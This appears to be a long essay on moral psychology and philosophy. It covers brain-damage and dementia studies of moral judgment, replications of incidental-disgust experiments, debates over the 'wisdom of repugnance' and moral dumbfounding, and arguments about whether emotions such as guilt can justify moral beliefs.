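This kind of damage may also affect judgments in cases where rules don't conflict. Young (2010), in *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent*, tested nine patients with it on simple wrongs such as attempted murder. The patients were unusually lenient about attempts that hurt nobody. The psychopathic prisoners in the 2012 study by Young, Koenigs and others were lenient about accidents instead. If both groups simply lacked "moral emotion", they should have made the same mistakes.

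The injury does more than weaken emotion. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe patients who have trouble comparing the value of options, thinking about the future and imagining how things might have gone. Some have false memories. Patients can also be too emotional in some situations. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player offers to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses, they reject unfair offers unusually often, apparently because they get angry.

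*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, by McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), provides some evidence against the idea that patients approve of smothering the baby because they can't properly imagine doing it. The participants had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory and for imagining scenes. They approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people, and their skin responses during the task were stronger. So poor imagination alone doesn't seem to make people more willing to sacrifice someone.

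Skin responses in other studies support the same conclusion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes work by Giovanna Moretto and others in which healthy people with stronger responses to a dilemma were less likely to approve of the harm. Patients with frontal damage approved of it without first showing these responses. But as in the Iowa Gambling Task, a skin response shows only arousal, which may occur because the person has already decided that the act is terrible.

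### Damage in childhood

If people need emotion mainly to learn right from wrong, brain damage that impairs emotion should have worse effects when it happens early. Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and others tested this with eight people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged at age 16 or younger. The researchers compared this group with nine people who had suffered other brain damage when young, and with the adult-onset patients and healthy people from the 2007 study (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer*).

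People with early frontal damage were more willing than any other group to break a moral rule or hurt someone for their own benefit. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), one patient said it would be fine to lie on a CV or harm an annoying boss. Patients injured before the age of five approved of such acts most often, followed by those injured later in childhood. Those injured as adults, like healthy people, rarely approved of them.

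This fits Blair's account, in which children learn from other people's distress not to hurt them. A man who injures the same part of his brain at forty has already learned this. The patients with early damage had still learned some things about morality. For example, they gave normal answers about lying to protect others from physical harm. The researchers concluded that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests.

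There were only eight patients, so the order of the age groups depends on a few people in each. Early damage also changes a childhood in other ways. A boy who can't plan or control himself may do badly at school, lose his friends and wear out his parents until they give up correcting him. He would then have fewer chances to learn moral rules even if his emotions were normal. Including people with other early brain damage helps to rule out the effects of being ill as a child, but not the effects of being unusually difficult to bring up. The questions again asked what people would do, so some patients may have known that harming the boss was wrong and just been franker about their temptations.

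Taber-Thomas and colleagues also reanalysed answers from psychopathic prisoners, who were more willing than other prisoners to approve of selfish harm. Cima's group had found no such difference among their 14 psychopathic offenders. If Taber-Thomas's result is right, psychopaths resemble people whose brains were damaged early in life more than people whose brains were damaged in adulthood, which suggests a failure of emotional learning. But many other things could make someone selfish.

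### Losing an aversion to harm

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and often changes people's conduct before it seriously affects their memory. A considerate man in his fifties may begin to steal or make cruel remarks to his wife, although he presumably learned long ago that this is wrong.

Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, compared 23 patients who had this disease with 20 who had Alzheimer's disease. The patients repeatedly chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. They always got the money themselves, but the shocks were sometimes for them and sometimes for another person. The researchers used these choices to estimate each patient's aversion to harm, κ, with the formula:

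ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much better or worse the more painful option seems overall. Suppose a patient can get six more units of money if someone else receives four more shocks. If κ is 0.7, ΔV is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, so he will tend to refuse. If κ is 0.4, ΔV is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, so he will tend to accept.

On average, the patients with frontotemporal dementia had a κ 0.33 lower for shocks to other people, after adjustment for age, sex and general mental decline. Among all the patients, those with a lower κ tended to break more rules and show less concern for others, according to family members. They also tended to have a thinner cortex in the right ventromedial and orbitofrontal region, just above the eyes. Patients with a lower κ weren't more aggressive, so this kind of indifference probably doesn't explain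 why some patients shout at people or hit them.

The patients were also less averse to shocks for themselves, by 0.32, so they may have become less sensitive to bad outcomes in general rather than callous towards others. The formula gives the same κ to someone who cares little about shocks and someone who is unusually keen on money. The patients knew that nobody would get a shock, so a patient who accepted the money might have been treating the choice as a game.

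The results are better evidence about how patients act than about how they judge, since Phan and colleagues didn't ask whether it was wrong to shock people for money. A patient could take the money and still say it was wrong. If so, the disease would have weakened the feeling that used to stop him but left his moral knowledge intact. It would be useful to ask the same patients both what they would do and what they think is right.

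### Why approving of a sacrifice isn't a sign of greater concern

Researchers often call it a "utilitarian" judgement when someone approves of sacrificing one person to save several. Frontal patients might make this judgement because, like people with psychopathic traits, they mind the killing less, and not because they care more about the overall results, as the name suggests. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes both possibilities. People with greater working memory capacity were more likely to approve of direct harm, which suggests that some people reason their way past an aversion to it. People with less concern for others were also more likely to approve, and they may have little aversion to overcome.

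*Cold or calculating?* uses brain imaging to compare two explanations for why people make counterintuitive utilitarian judgements. They may feel less concern for others, or they may only seem cold because they reason more carefully, as utilitarians like to think. The study linked these judgements to reduced activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, and interpreted this as a weaker aversion to harming people. It is risky to infer a missing feeling from reduced brain activity, but the result fits people's reports of their own concern for others.

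The philosopher Guy Kahane also objects to the idea that utilitarian judgements come from reasoning and opposing judgements from emotion. He thinks the real contrast is between intuitive and counterintuitive judgements. Most people immediately approve of lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, which also has the best results. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong has to override that intuition. In the footbridge case, it is the utilitarian who has to override an intuition, the one against pushing the man. So a patient who would push him may have lost that intuition without gaining any special respect for consequences.

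Someone who cared more than most people about the overall good should show it in other ways, such as by giving her own money to strangers in distant countries. In their 2015 experiments, Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several were not generally more impartial in this way. Their participants didn't have brain damage, so the result doesn't settle what happens in frontal patients. But the patients' families said the patients had become much less caring, so it would be surprising if they were willing to push a man off a bridge because they cared so much about the five on the track.

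## Disgust and feelings with unrelated causes

Suppose a juror hears a bribery case in a courtroom that smells of blocked drains, and the smell makes her feel slightly sick. If she mistakes the sickness for a reaction to the defendant, she may think worse of him. But her nausea is an incidental feeling. She would feel just as sick if he were innocent, so it is no evidence against him.

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore explained in the 1980s how people could make this mistake. On their account, people often use their feelings about a thing as information when they judge it. This usually works, because the thing is often what caused the feeling. But people can attribute a feeling to the wrong cause, especially if they haven't noticed the right one. In Schwarz and Clore's best-known study, people who answered the phone on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their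 lives than people who answered on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather, presumably because people then realised why they felt gloomy. The result may not be reliable, since Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later found no consistent effect of the weather on life satisfaction in survey answers from more than a million Americans.

The account predicts that a feeling with an unrelated cause will make people's moral judgements harsher, unless they notice the cause. Psychologists have mostly tested this with disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain why disgust suits these tests better than anger. People usually get angry because they already think somebody has done wrong, whereas rotten meat disgusts them without any moral thought.

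### Hypnosis, foul smells and dirty desks

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 people, told them that they would feel a sickening pang in the stomach whenever they read a certain word, and instructed them to forget being told this. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the others. The participants then read six stories and rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one using each word, so a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed".

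Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average rating was 73.9 when a story contained their word and 64.7 when it didn't. In a second experiment the gap was smaller, 73.4 against 69.6, and significant on one statistical test but not on another. The second experiment also included a new story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. His average wrongness rating was 14.0 when the story contained the reader's word and 2.7 when it didn't. One participant explained that it "just seems like he's up to something".

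Simone Schnall, Haidt and others used more ordinary methods in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). In one experiment they released a novelty "fart spray" near people judging acts such as sex between first cousins. On a seven-point scale, where lower numbers meant stronger condemnation, the average rating was 3.75 in clean air, 3.15 with a mild stink and 3.18 with a strong one. In three other experiments, participants sat at a sticky desk with old food near it, recalled something disgusting or watched the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. Disgust led to harsher judgements in these three only among people who said they were very aware of their bodily sensations.

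The same researchers had asked people to plunge an arm into something gooey, which made no difference to their moral judgements. They suggested that people discounted their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source. Schwarz and Clore's account predicts this. But if researchers can explain every failure by saying that participants noticed the cause, no result will count against the theory. And one of Wheatley and Haidt's participants, who remembered the instruction, reported that the word still disgusted her and affected her ratings.

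### The replications

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, published and unpublished, in which researchers aroused disgust unrelated to the acts participants were judging. The disgusted participants were harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, the average disgusted participant was harsher than about 54% of those who weren't made to feel disgust. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published studies for publication bias, the estimate fell to −0.01. In nearly all the experiments, the researchers had checked that participants were disgusted, so weak smells and mild films don't explain the small effect.

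In one experiment, people who had watched a disgusting film were more lenient in their moral judgements if they washed their hands afterwards. A replication large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size found none.

The effect seemed strongest for tastes and smells, and the most dramatic result of this kind came from Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged Wheatley and Haidt's six original stories more harshly than the water drinkers did, by 1.09 standard deviations. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), repeated this in 11 studies with 1,137 people:

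| Drink | Average wrongness rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bitter | 70.7 |
| Water | 68.9 |
| Fruit punch | 71.3 |

People found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7. In one of the analyses, they judged more harshly after drinking it than after drinking water. But those who drank fruit punch were at least as harsh, so disgust is an unlikely explanation.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reports a larger overall effect of 0.40 standard deviations across 101 studies. Forty of those studies measured how easily people feel disgust, without arousing any. In the other 61 the effect was 0.30, though it was practically zero for dirty surroundings and for washing. Salvo and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but they included only peer-reviewed work, which excluded the unpublished experiments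 in which Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. They also included Eskine's experiment but not its far larger replication. For these reasons, Landy and Goodwin's lower estimate is more believable.

Some psychologists think that disgust affects only judgements about "purity", which covers things like forbidden sex and contaminated food. One experiment with disgusting films found this, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, found something closer to the opposite. Their 36 Chinese students condemned cruelty more strongly when they smelled fish than when they smelled strawberries, but the smells made no difference to how they judged acts such as drinking urine. Small studies are likely to contradict each other in this way when the effect is weak or non-existent.

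People who are easily disgusted tend to be more judgemental. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) put the correlation at 0.23, using data from 72,443 people. This correlation doesn't necessarily mean that disgust makes people judgemental. Landy and Goodwin point out that people with strict standards may be more likely to notice things like an unwashed neighbour or dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgusted more often.

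### What the weak effects show

Joshua May doubted the disgust experiments before most of the replications appeared. In *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (2014), he argues that the original results, even taken at face value, are too small to support the claims philosophers have based on them. Prinz, for example, wrote that hypnotised participants tended to condemn Dan. But a rating of 14 out of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong", and only two of the 63 participants seem to have thought Dan did something seriously wrong. In Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment, the word made a significant difference to only two of the six stories.

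For comparison, May cites a study in which people judged an act more harshly if they read about it in a difficult font after three stories in an easy one. The difference was about one point on a ten-point scale, which looks similar in size to the effects of disgust. An effect of this size doesn't show that moral judgement is based on fonts, or on disgust. May concludes that feelings like disgust play a minor part in moral judgement, perhaps making people slightly harsher about acts they already think are wrong.

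Like the sentimentalists, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong relied on these experiments. He argued that because emotions such as disgust can distort moral beliefs, nobody should trust a moral intuition without independent confirmation. May replies that such weak effects support this argument no better than they support sentimentalism. If a sickening smell hardly changes what people think of bribery, the juror has little reason to worry that the smell of the drains changed her verdict. But the experiments tested brief disgust in a laboratory, so this reassurance may not extend to someone who has been frightened or furious for weeks.

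The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers sentimentalists the reply that incidental feelings are the wrong test of their view. Sentimentalists think people condemn cheating because it makes them angry, which doesn't imply that a bad smell will make them condemn anything. Similarly, a wine taster can ignore the smell of the drains outside and still judge the wine by its smell.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the failed replications refute sentimentalism. But it leaves sentimentalists without the experiments that seemed to show a feeling causing a verdict by itself. They can still point out that people condemn the kinds of act that independently upset them, which the encyclopedia says would be a coincidence if moral judgement came from reason. A rationalist could answer that people get angry about being cheated for the same reason that cheating is wrong, which is that it harms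 them. People may also be angry because they have already judged that the cheat did wrong. Experiments with smells were supposed to avoid this problem. It is harder to avoid with integral emotions, since changing how people feel about an act usually means changing the act.

### Disgust at the act itself

The best-known defence of integral disgust is "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay by the bioethicist Leon Kass. Scientists had just announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Kass wanted a ban on human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people have come to accept some things that once revolted them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. His examples included father-daughter incest, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He doubted that any argument could fully account for the horror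 of such acts, but he didn't think this made the horror less justified.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that disgust is about contamination, not harm. People refuse juice after someone has dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, though they know it is safe. They also extend the idea of contamination to other people. Antisemites described Jews as slimy and diseased, upper-caste Hindus avoided the touch of "untouchables", and campaigners against gay rights dwelt on faeces and blood. Nussbaum contrasts disgust with indignation, which involves the belief that someone has caused a harm or done an injustice. Other people can examine whether that belief is true, whereas someone who finds his neighbours disgusting hasn't accused them of anything they could deny.

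The philosopher Daniel Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from the evolution of disgust. In *Yuck!* (2011), he argues that disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites. Eating infected meat can kill a person, while throwing away good meat only wastes a meal, so a useful disgust response will produce many false alarms. Human groups later used the same response to enforce their customs and mark off outsiders. Kelly thinks disgust kept its tendency to produce false alarms, and that we should therefore give it no weight in deciding whether something is wrong.

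Some evidence suggests that disgust still responds mainly to signs of disease. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, people attributed disgust largely to events that might expose someone to infection, including good deeds such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated infection from immorality, the link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared. Only 5.5% of participants showed a significant correlation between the two, close to the 5% expected by chance. The study was small and used written descriptions. But if people are about as likely to feel disgust at the nurse's kindness as at a crime involving the same mess, disgust can't help them tell which act is wrong.

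An emotion's origin doesn't settle what it is good for now, since people can learn to be disgusted by new things, and some are disgusted by torture. People have also felt disgust toward despised groups, which is a more serious problem for Kass. Many white Americans once felt revolted by marriages between black and white people, and they could have said, as Kass did, that their revulsion was wiser than any argument. Kass doesn't defend every feeling of repugnance, but to separate the wise ones from the prejudiced ones, he needs some test other than how strongly people feel or how hard they find it to explain the feeling.

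### Julie and Mark again

Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, the siblings who had sex once, is a harder case for Kass's critics because most people share the revulsion and few regard it as a prejudice. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy used the story in an unpublished study in 2000. An interviewer challenged each reason that participants gave, mainly by reminding them that nobody was harmed. The share who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% to 32% during the interview, so about two-thirds still disapproved at the end, often after admitting that they couldn't say why. Haidt and his colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding", and Haidt took it as evidence that the judgement had come from a flash of revulsion.

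In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people had reasons but had stopped giving them. They first asked 24 students how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it much easier to believe that the siblings would keep the secret (83) than that the sex wouldn't damage their relationship (25) or have any bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

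In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's group had, and 21 of them disapproved. None of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

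Some participants had also abandoned reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. Someone who objects that the siblings *could* have hurt each other can still object after hearing that they didn't, just as she can object to drunk driving when the driver gets home safely. In a third study, which accounted for people's beliefs about harm and their moral principles, the estimated rate of dumbfounding was about zero.

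These were small groups of psychology students, and in the second study the researchers gave them a list of possible harms to choose from. The students might also have expected harm because the act disgusted them, as people who dislike nuclear power tend to think it dangerous. Two earlier findings by Royzman and others make this less likely. People who expected harm were more likely to condemn Julie and Mark, but people who were easily disgusted in general were not. And in cases where incest was the only way to prevent something terrible, people's verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy.

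Expecting harm doesn't fully explain disapproval, though. Of the seven students in the second study who didn't disapprove, five also expected bad consequences. They may have thought the siblings were entitled to take the risk.

The results support Jacobson and Railton's suggestion that unease about the siblings is a response to a real risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the imagined example of the atmosphere at Julie's wedding three years later. On this view, people who search for reasons after condemning the siblings may be trying to work out what they were reacting to, rather than inventing excuses. Railton thinks that experience trains many intuitions, but he doesn't need to assume that anyone has first-hand experience of incest, because most people know from their own families how long a secret or a jealousy can last.

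A man who is disgusted by the sight of two men kissing could defend his disgust in the same way, by saying that he senses a danger he can't name. But he can check whether the danger exists. He can get to know some gay couples and see whether their relationships harm them or anyone else more than other people's relationships do. If he finds that they don't, and still feels disgusted, he can no longer say that his disgust is a sign of harm.

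## Whether an emotion can justify a moral belief

At dinner, a man makes a joke about his friend's divorce. Everyone laughs, including the friend, but his smile stiffens and he goes home early. The man has always thought that friends can joke about anything. On the way home he feels guilty and comes to believe that he did something wrong. The guilt clearly helped cause this belief, but philosophers disagree about whether it also gives him a good reason to hold it.

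A person may feel guilty after mocking someone's misfortune. If they already accepted a rule against such mockery, they wouldn't need the guilt to work out that they had broken it. The guilt matters more when they have no such rule and the feeling comes first.

### The argument from perception

Philosophers who think the guilt does justify his belief often compare emotions with the senses. A woman who sees a bear in the woods is justified in believing that there is a bear, and she doesn't have to prove first that her eyes work. Kauppinen (2013), in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, defends a general principle of this kind. If something appears to a person to be so, she has some justification for believing it, unless she has sufficient reason to doubt the appearance. The argument then runs:

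1. An experience in which something appears to be so gives a person some justification for believing it, unless she has reason to doubt the experience.
2. An emotion is an experience of this kind, or close enough to one. It presents its object as having a certain value, much as sight presents an object as having a certain colour.
3. So an emotion gives a person some justification for believing that its object has that value, unless she has reason to doubt the emotion.

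The best-known defenders of this view are Sabine Döring, Robert Roberts, Christine Tappolet and Adam Pelser. Döring's example, which Milona (2021) quotes in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, is indignation at the harsh punishment of a toddler. The punishment seems unjust to the indignant person, just as the cat seems to be on the mat to someone who sees it there. Roberts adds that a frightened person is aware of the threat in feeling afraid, and that the feeling is not an extra sensation on top of this appearance. Tappolet, whom Harrison (2021) quotes in *Affective Justification*, holds that fear not only prompts people to believe that something is fearsome but also gives them defeasible justification for believing it.

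If the perceptual argument works, it solves an old problem about where moral justification can stop. Suppose someone asks the man why his joke was wrong, and he says it humiliated his friend. Asked why that was wrong, he says humiliation is painful and his friend had done nothing to deserve it. If the questions continue, he will have to give reasons forever, argue in a circle or stop at something that needs no further reason. Rationalists stop at moral truths they find self-evident, but critics object that this requires a mysterious faculty for recognising such truths. The perceptual argument would let the man stop at an experience that nearly everyone has had.

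The argument would also explain some changes of mind. In *Moral Experience* (2022), Hutton discusses the philosopher Richard Werner's example of Fred, who has read the utilitarian literature carefully and accepts that slavery would be justified in a few rare cases. Then he watches *Roots*, a television series about American slavery, feels horror and anguish, and gives up utilitarianism because slavery is obviously wrong. Hutton points out that Fred already knew what his theory implied, so he probably didn't change his mind by reasoning from his existing beliefs.

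Fred's story is good evidence that emotions can lead people to new moral beliefs. It is weaker evidence that emotions justify those beliefs, because we already agree with Fred about slavery. A skilful film that glorified slave-owners might have moved him just as strongly to approve of slavery.

### Guilt that is itself unjustified

It makes sense to ask someone why he feels guilty and to expect reasons, but it makes little sense to ask him to justify seeing a postbox as red. The philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks that perceptual experiences can support beliefs without needing support themselves because they are neither justified nor unjustified. Emotions can be justified or unjustified, so they seem poorly suited to ending a chain of reasons.

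A justified emotion is different from a fitting one. The man's guilt is fitting if he really did something wrong and is to blame for it. Whether it is good or useful to feel guilty is a separate question. In *Emotional Justification* (2019), Echeverri gives the example of someone who laughs at a sexist joke in front of his boss. It may be wrong for him to be amused, and it is certainly unwise, but his amusement is fitting if the joke is funny.

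Roughly, an emotion is justified if it would fit the situation as the person has good reason to see it. So an emotion can be fitting but not justified, or the reverse. The table is based on the assumption that it is wrong to humiliate a friend for a laugh.

| What really happened | Why the man feels guilty | Fitting? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joke humiliated his friend | He saw his friend's smile stiffen | Yes | Yes |
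| The joke humiliated his friend | He noticed nothing, but feels guilty after every party | Yes | No |
| His friend had just read some bad news on his phone | He saw his friend's smile stiffen | No | Yes |
| His friend enjoyed the joke | He noticed nothing, but feels guilty after every party | No | No |

Cowan (2018), in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, accepts that unjustified guilt can't justify a moral belief, so he gives up the claim that an emotion can end the demand for reasons altogether. If the man has no good reason to think he hurt his friend, his guilt gives him no reason to think he did wrong. But the belief that he hurt his friend is not a moral belief. Cowan argues that if it is justified, the guilt can justify a moral belief even if the man doesn't already have a justified moral belief to support it, so guilt would still be a source of moral justification.

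Cowan argues that even if guilt can justify beliefs and also needs justification, it doesn't follow that guilt can justify itself. Many things can confer a status on others but not on themselves. A judge, for example, has the authority to sentence a criminal but not herself.

Cowan's main reply is good, but it depends on how the man gets from "I hurt him" to guilt. In Cowan's own example, James reveals intimate details about his partner at a work Christmas party. He feels guilty in light of other things he accepts, such as that his partner matters to him and that trust is important in a relationship. Cowan says that none of these directly supports the belief that James acted wrongly. But the importance of trust is already close to a moral belief, and a critic could say that it is what justifies James's conclusion. Cowan also concedes that James might have reached a justified judgement from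 the same starting points without feeling guilty, unless the way guilt feels adds something.

### Brady's search for reasons

The philosopher Michael Brady argues that the purpose of emotions is to direct our attention to what may be important and prompt us to look for reasons that bear on whether the emotion is right. Suppose somebody hears a noise downstairs as she is falling asleep. She is afraid, so she listens for other noises and tries to think of harmless explanations. On his view, the fear only stands in for reasons until she finds them. Once she remembers that she left a window open, or hears footsteps, she should rely on that instead of her fear.

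The way people defend their beliefs seems to support Brady. If someone asks why a dog is dangerous, "because it is rabid" is a good answer and "because I am afraid of it" is a poor one. The man would not convince anyone that his joke was wrong by saying that he feels guilty about it. Brady also thinks we should aim to understand moral matters, not just to have justified beliefs about them. If the man knew only that he felt guilty, he wouldn't know whether to apologise for the subject of the joke or for telling it in front of other people.

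Echeverri objects that people don't always search. Someone running from a dog has no time to consider whether the dog is dangerous, but her fear still seems to make her aware of the danger. He also points out that an emotion can direct attention to what matters only if it already responds to what matters.

Cowan has a simpler explanation of why people mention the facts rather than the feeling. Since guilt can't justify anything unless the beliefs behind it are justified, a person who defends his guilt naturally begins with those beliefs. A person can also have a justified belief without being able to defend it well. For example, most people would struggle to give a non-circular argument that two plus two is four.

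I think the best reply to Brady is to ask what the man will find when he searches. He may remember that his friend had told him about the divorce in confidence, and that a colleague of his friend's was at the table. Someone could know both facts and still think the joke was harmless fun. If the man needs his guilt to see that they count against the joke, finding them hasn't made the guilt redundant. But if he can see this just by thinking about them, Brady is right that the guilt was only a prompt. So this dispute depends on the one between sentimentalists and rationalists.

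Either way, Brady gives good practical advice. If the man thinks carefully about the evening, asks his friend, and finds nothing wrong with what he did, he should become less confident that he did wrong.

### Fear of a harmless spider

Many people are afraid of house spiders even though they know the spiders are harmless. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against a person's own judgement. Such emotions seem to support the comparison with perception. In a well-known visual illusion, two squares on a chequered board are the same shade of grey, but one looks lighter because it seems to be in shadow. It still looks lighter after people have checked that the shades match. A person who fears a spider she knows to be harmless seems to be in a similar position. She isn't contradicting herself, as she would be if she believed both that the spider was dangerous and that it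 wasn't.

But the comparison is imperfect. Nobody criticises a person for still seeing the illusion, whereas the fear does seem slightly irrational. Kauppinen suggests this is because we expect reasons to have more influence on emotions than on eyesight. The frightened person also risks slipping into a belief she has good reason to reject.

The perceptual argument applies only when a person has no sufficient reason to doubt the emotion, so persistent fear doesn't refute it. Echeverri's example is Carlos, whose therapist has told him that most spiders in New York are harmless. Carlos sees a small spider in his bathroom and keeps shaking even though he tells himself not to be afraid. Unknown to him, this spider is venomous, so his fear is fitting. But he has good reason to distrust the fear, so it doesn't justify him in believing that he is in danger.

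The same could happen to the man at dinner. Suppose his friend phones the next day to say he left early because of the babysitter and has been repeating the joke to everyone. If the man believes him and still feels guilty a week later, the guilt no longer gives him a reason to think he did wrong. Feeling it every day doesn't add evidence either, just as looking at the illusion again doesn't add evidence that the squares differ.

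When a feeling conflicts with a moral belief, sometimes the belief should change. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery. But when he has the chance, it feels wrong, and he lies to protect Jim. Kauppinen uses the case to show that a moral feeling can move someone to act against his belief. Huck's feeling was also a better guide to what he should do than his belief.

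A conflict between a feeling and a belief therefore doesn't by itself show which one to give up. Carlos's belief rests on evidence about spiders that is independent of his fear. Huck took his belief from a society that profited from slavery, and he has no comparable evidence for it. People in Huck's position should ask where the belief came from before they dismiss the feeling.

### Feelings that repeat a belief

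People's feelings depend on what they already believe and care about. If a man who feels guilty about mocking someone grew up in a strict religious family that condemned all mockery, his guilt might just be an effect of that teaching. If so, he would be counting the same evidence twice by taking his guilt as further support for the rule against mockery.

In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, Hutton (2024) describes a similar problem for perception, using the example of Julia, who has concluded by faulty reasoning that homosexuality is wrong. When she sees two men kissing, her belief makes the kiss look wrong to her. This gives her no new reason to think it is wrong, because the apparent wrongness came from the belief she already had.

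But emotions don't always agree with existing beliefs. Hutton discusses George Orwell's essay "A Hanging", in which Orwell watches a condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle and realises for the first time how wrong it is to kill a healthy, conscious person. He also discusses Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed in a theory of progress that, on Hutton's reading, sometimes justified executions. After Tolstoy saw an execution in Paris and heard the severed head drop into the box, he decided that no theory could justify it. Whatever justified these new beliefs, Orwell and Tolstoy weren't just repeating what they already thought. The same is true of the man at dinner, who believed that friends can joke about anything until he felt guilty.

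His guilt is independent of his moral beliefs, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. Hutton's next example is Katherine, who has no moral objection to homosexuality but tends to feel hostile towards gay people. She sees the same kiss, feels outraged and comes to believe that it is wrong. Her outrage doesn't reflect a moral belief she already held, but it still doesn't seem to justify her new one.

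It is harder to avoid the way emotions depend on what people care about. The man feels guilty for hurting his friend partly because he cares about him, and he might have felt nothing if he had hurt a stranger. This doesn't discredit his guilt, since people often notice a harm only because they care about the victim. But he can't conclude from a lack of guilt that he has treated strangers well. He would also have reason to doubt his guilt if he mainly cared about keeping an invitation to his friend's holiday house.

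So a defender of the perceptual argument needs to explain why the man's guilt might justify his belief when Katherine's outrage doesn't justify hers. Both feelings came without any supporting moral belief, and they may seem equally convincing to the people who have them.

### Kauppinen: emotions as moral intuitions

Kauppinen thinks that some moral intuitions consist of emotions. When a man feels guilty about a joke he made, the joke seems wrong to him without his inferring this from anything else. The impression would be hard to shake off, and it moves him to apologise. Intuitions about logic don't move people to act this way, which is one of Kauppinen's reasons for thinking that moral intuitions are different.

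On Kauppinen's account, what makes an emotion moral is that the person feeling it expects others to share it. He says that he resents people who drive slowly in good weather but doesn't expect everybody else to resent them, whereas he does expect others to share his anger when someone cuts in front of him.

Kauppinen also borrows Hume's idea of a common point of view, which people with different interests and tastes can share. To take it up, the man has to get the facts right, set aside what he stands to gain or lose, and imagine himself in the position of each person at the table, including his friend. If his guilt was really worry about the holiday house, it should fade. If he still feels guilty, he has removed some common reasons for distrusting an emotion, and Kauppinen thinks his belief then has some justification.

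This gives Kauppinen an answer about Katherine, whose outrage would probably not survive an honest attempt to imagine being one of the two men. But people can easily think they have been impartial when they haven't. Kauppinen says that anyone equally well placed who takes up the common point of view will agree, but this follows from how he defines that point of view, so it doesn't help the man find out whether he has taken it up. Asking the other guests what they thought might help more.

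Harrison has a more basic objection to the principle that appearances justify beliefs unless there is reason for doubt. She describes an interviewer who has a bad feeling about a job candidate and can't say why. The candidate seems dishonest to the interviewer, so on this principle she has at least some justification for believing that he is. Harrison thinks the interviewer has none. Kauppinen could reply that the interviewer does have a reason for doubt, because everyone knows such feelings often come from prejudice. But if well-known facts about prejudice are reason enough to doubt an emotion, few emotions will justify beliefs until the person has checked them.

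### Echeverri: how ordinary facts justify an emotion

Echeverri asks what justifies the emotion itself. One simple answer is that the facts a person is aware of are enough. On this view, someone who sees that a dog has big teeth and is moving erratically is justified in fearing it. Echeverri objects that some harmless dogs have big teeth and others move erratically because they are happy, so being aware of these features is not enough to justify fear.

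The gap would close if the person already knew that such features make a dog dangerous. But then she must have learned about danger independently of her fear, and fear would no longer be how she finds out about it. Echeverri proposes that she also has a disposition to respond to certain features with fear. Suppose a zoo visitor notices that the gorilla's cage is open and is immediately afraid. A keeper who has fed the gorilla since it was young sees the same open door, stays calm and rushes to close it. They have the same information but different dispositions. The visitor's fear follows from what she sees without any reasoning, much as an expert birdwatcher recognises a canary on sight.

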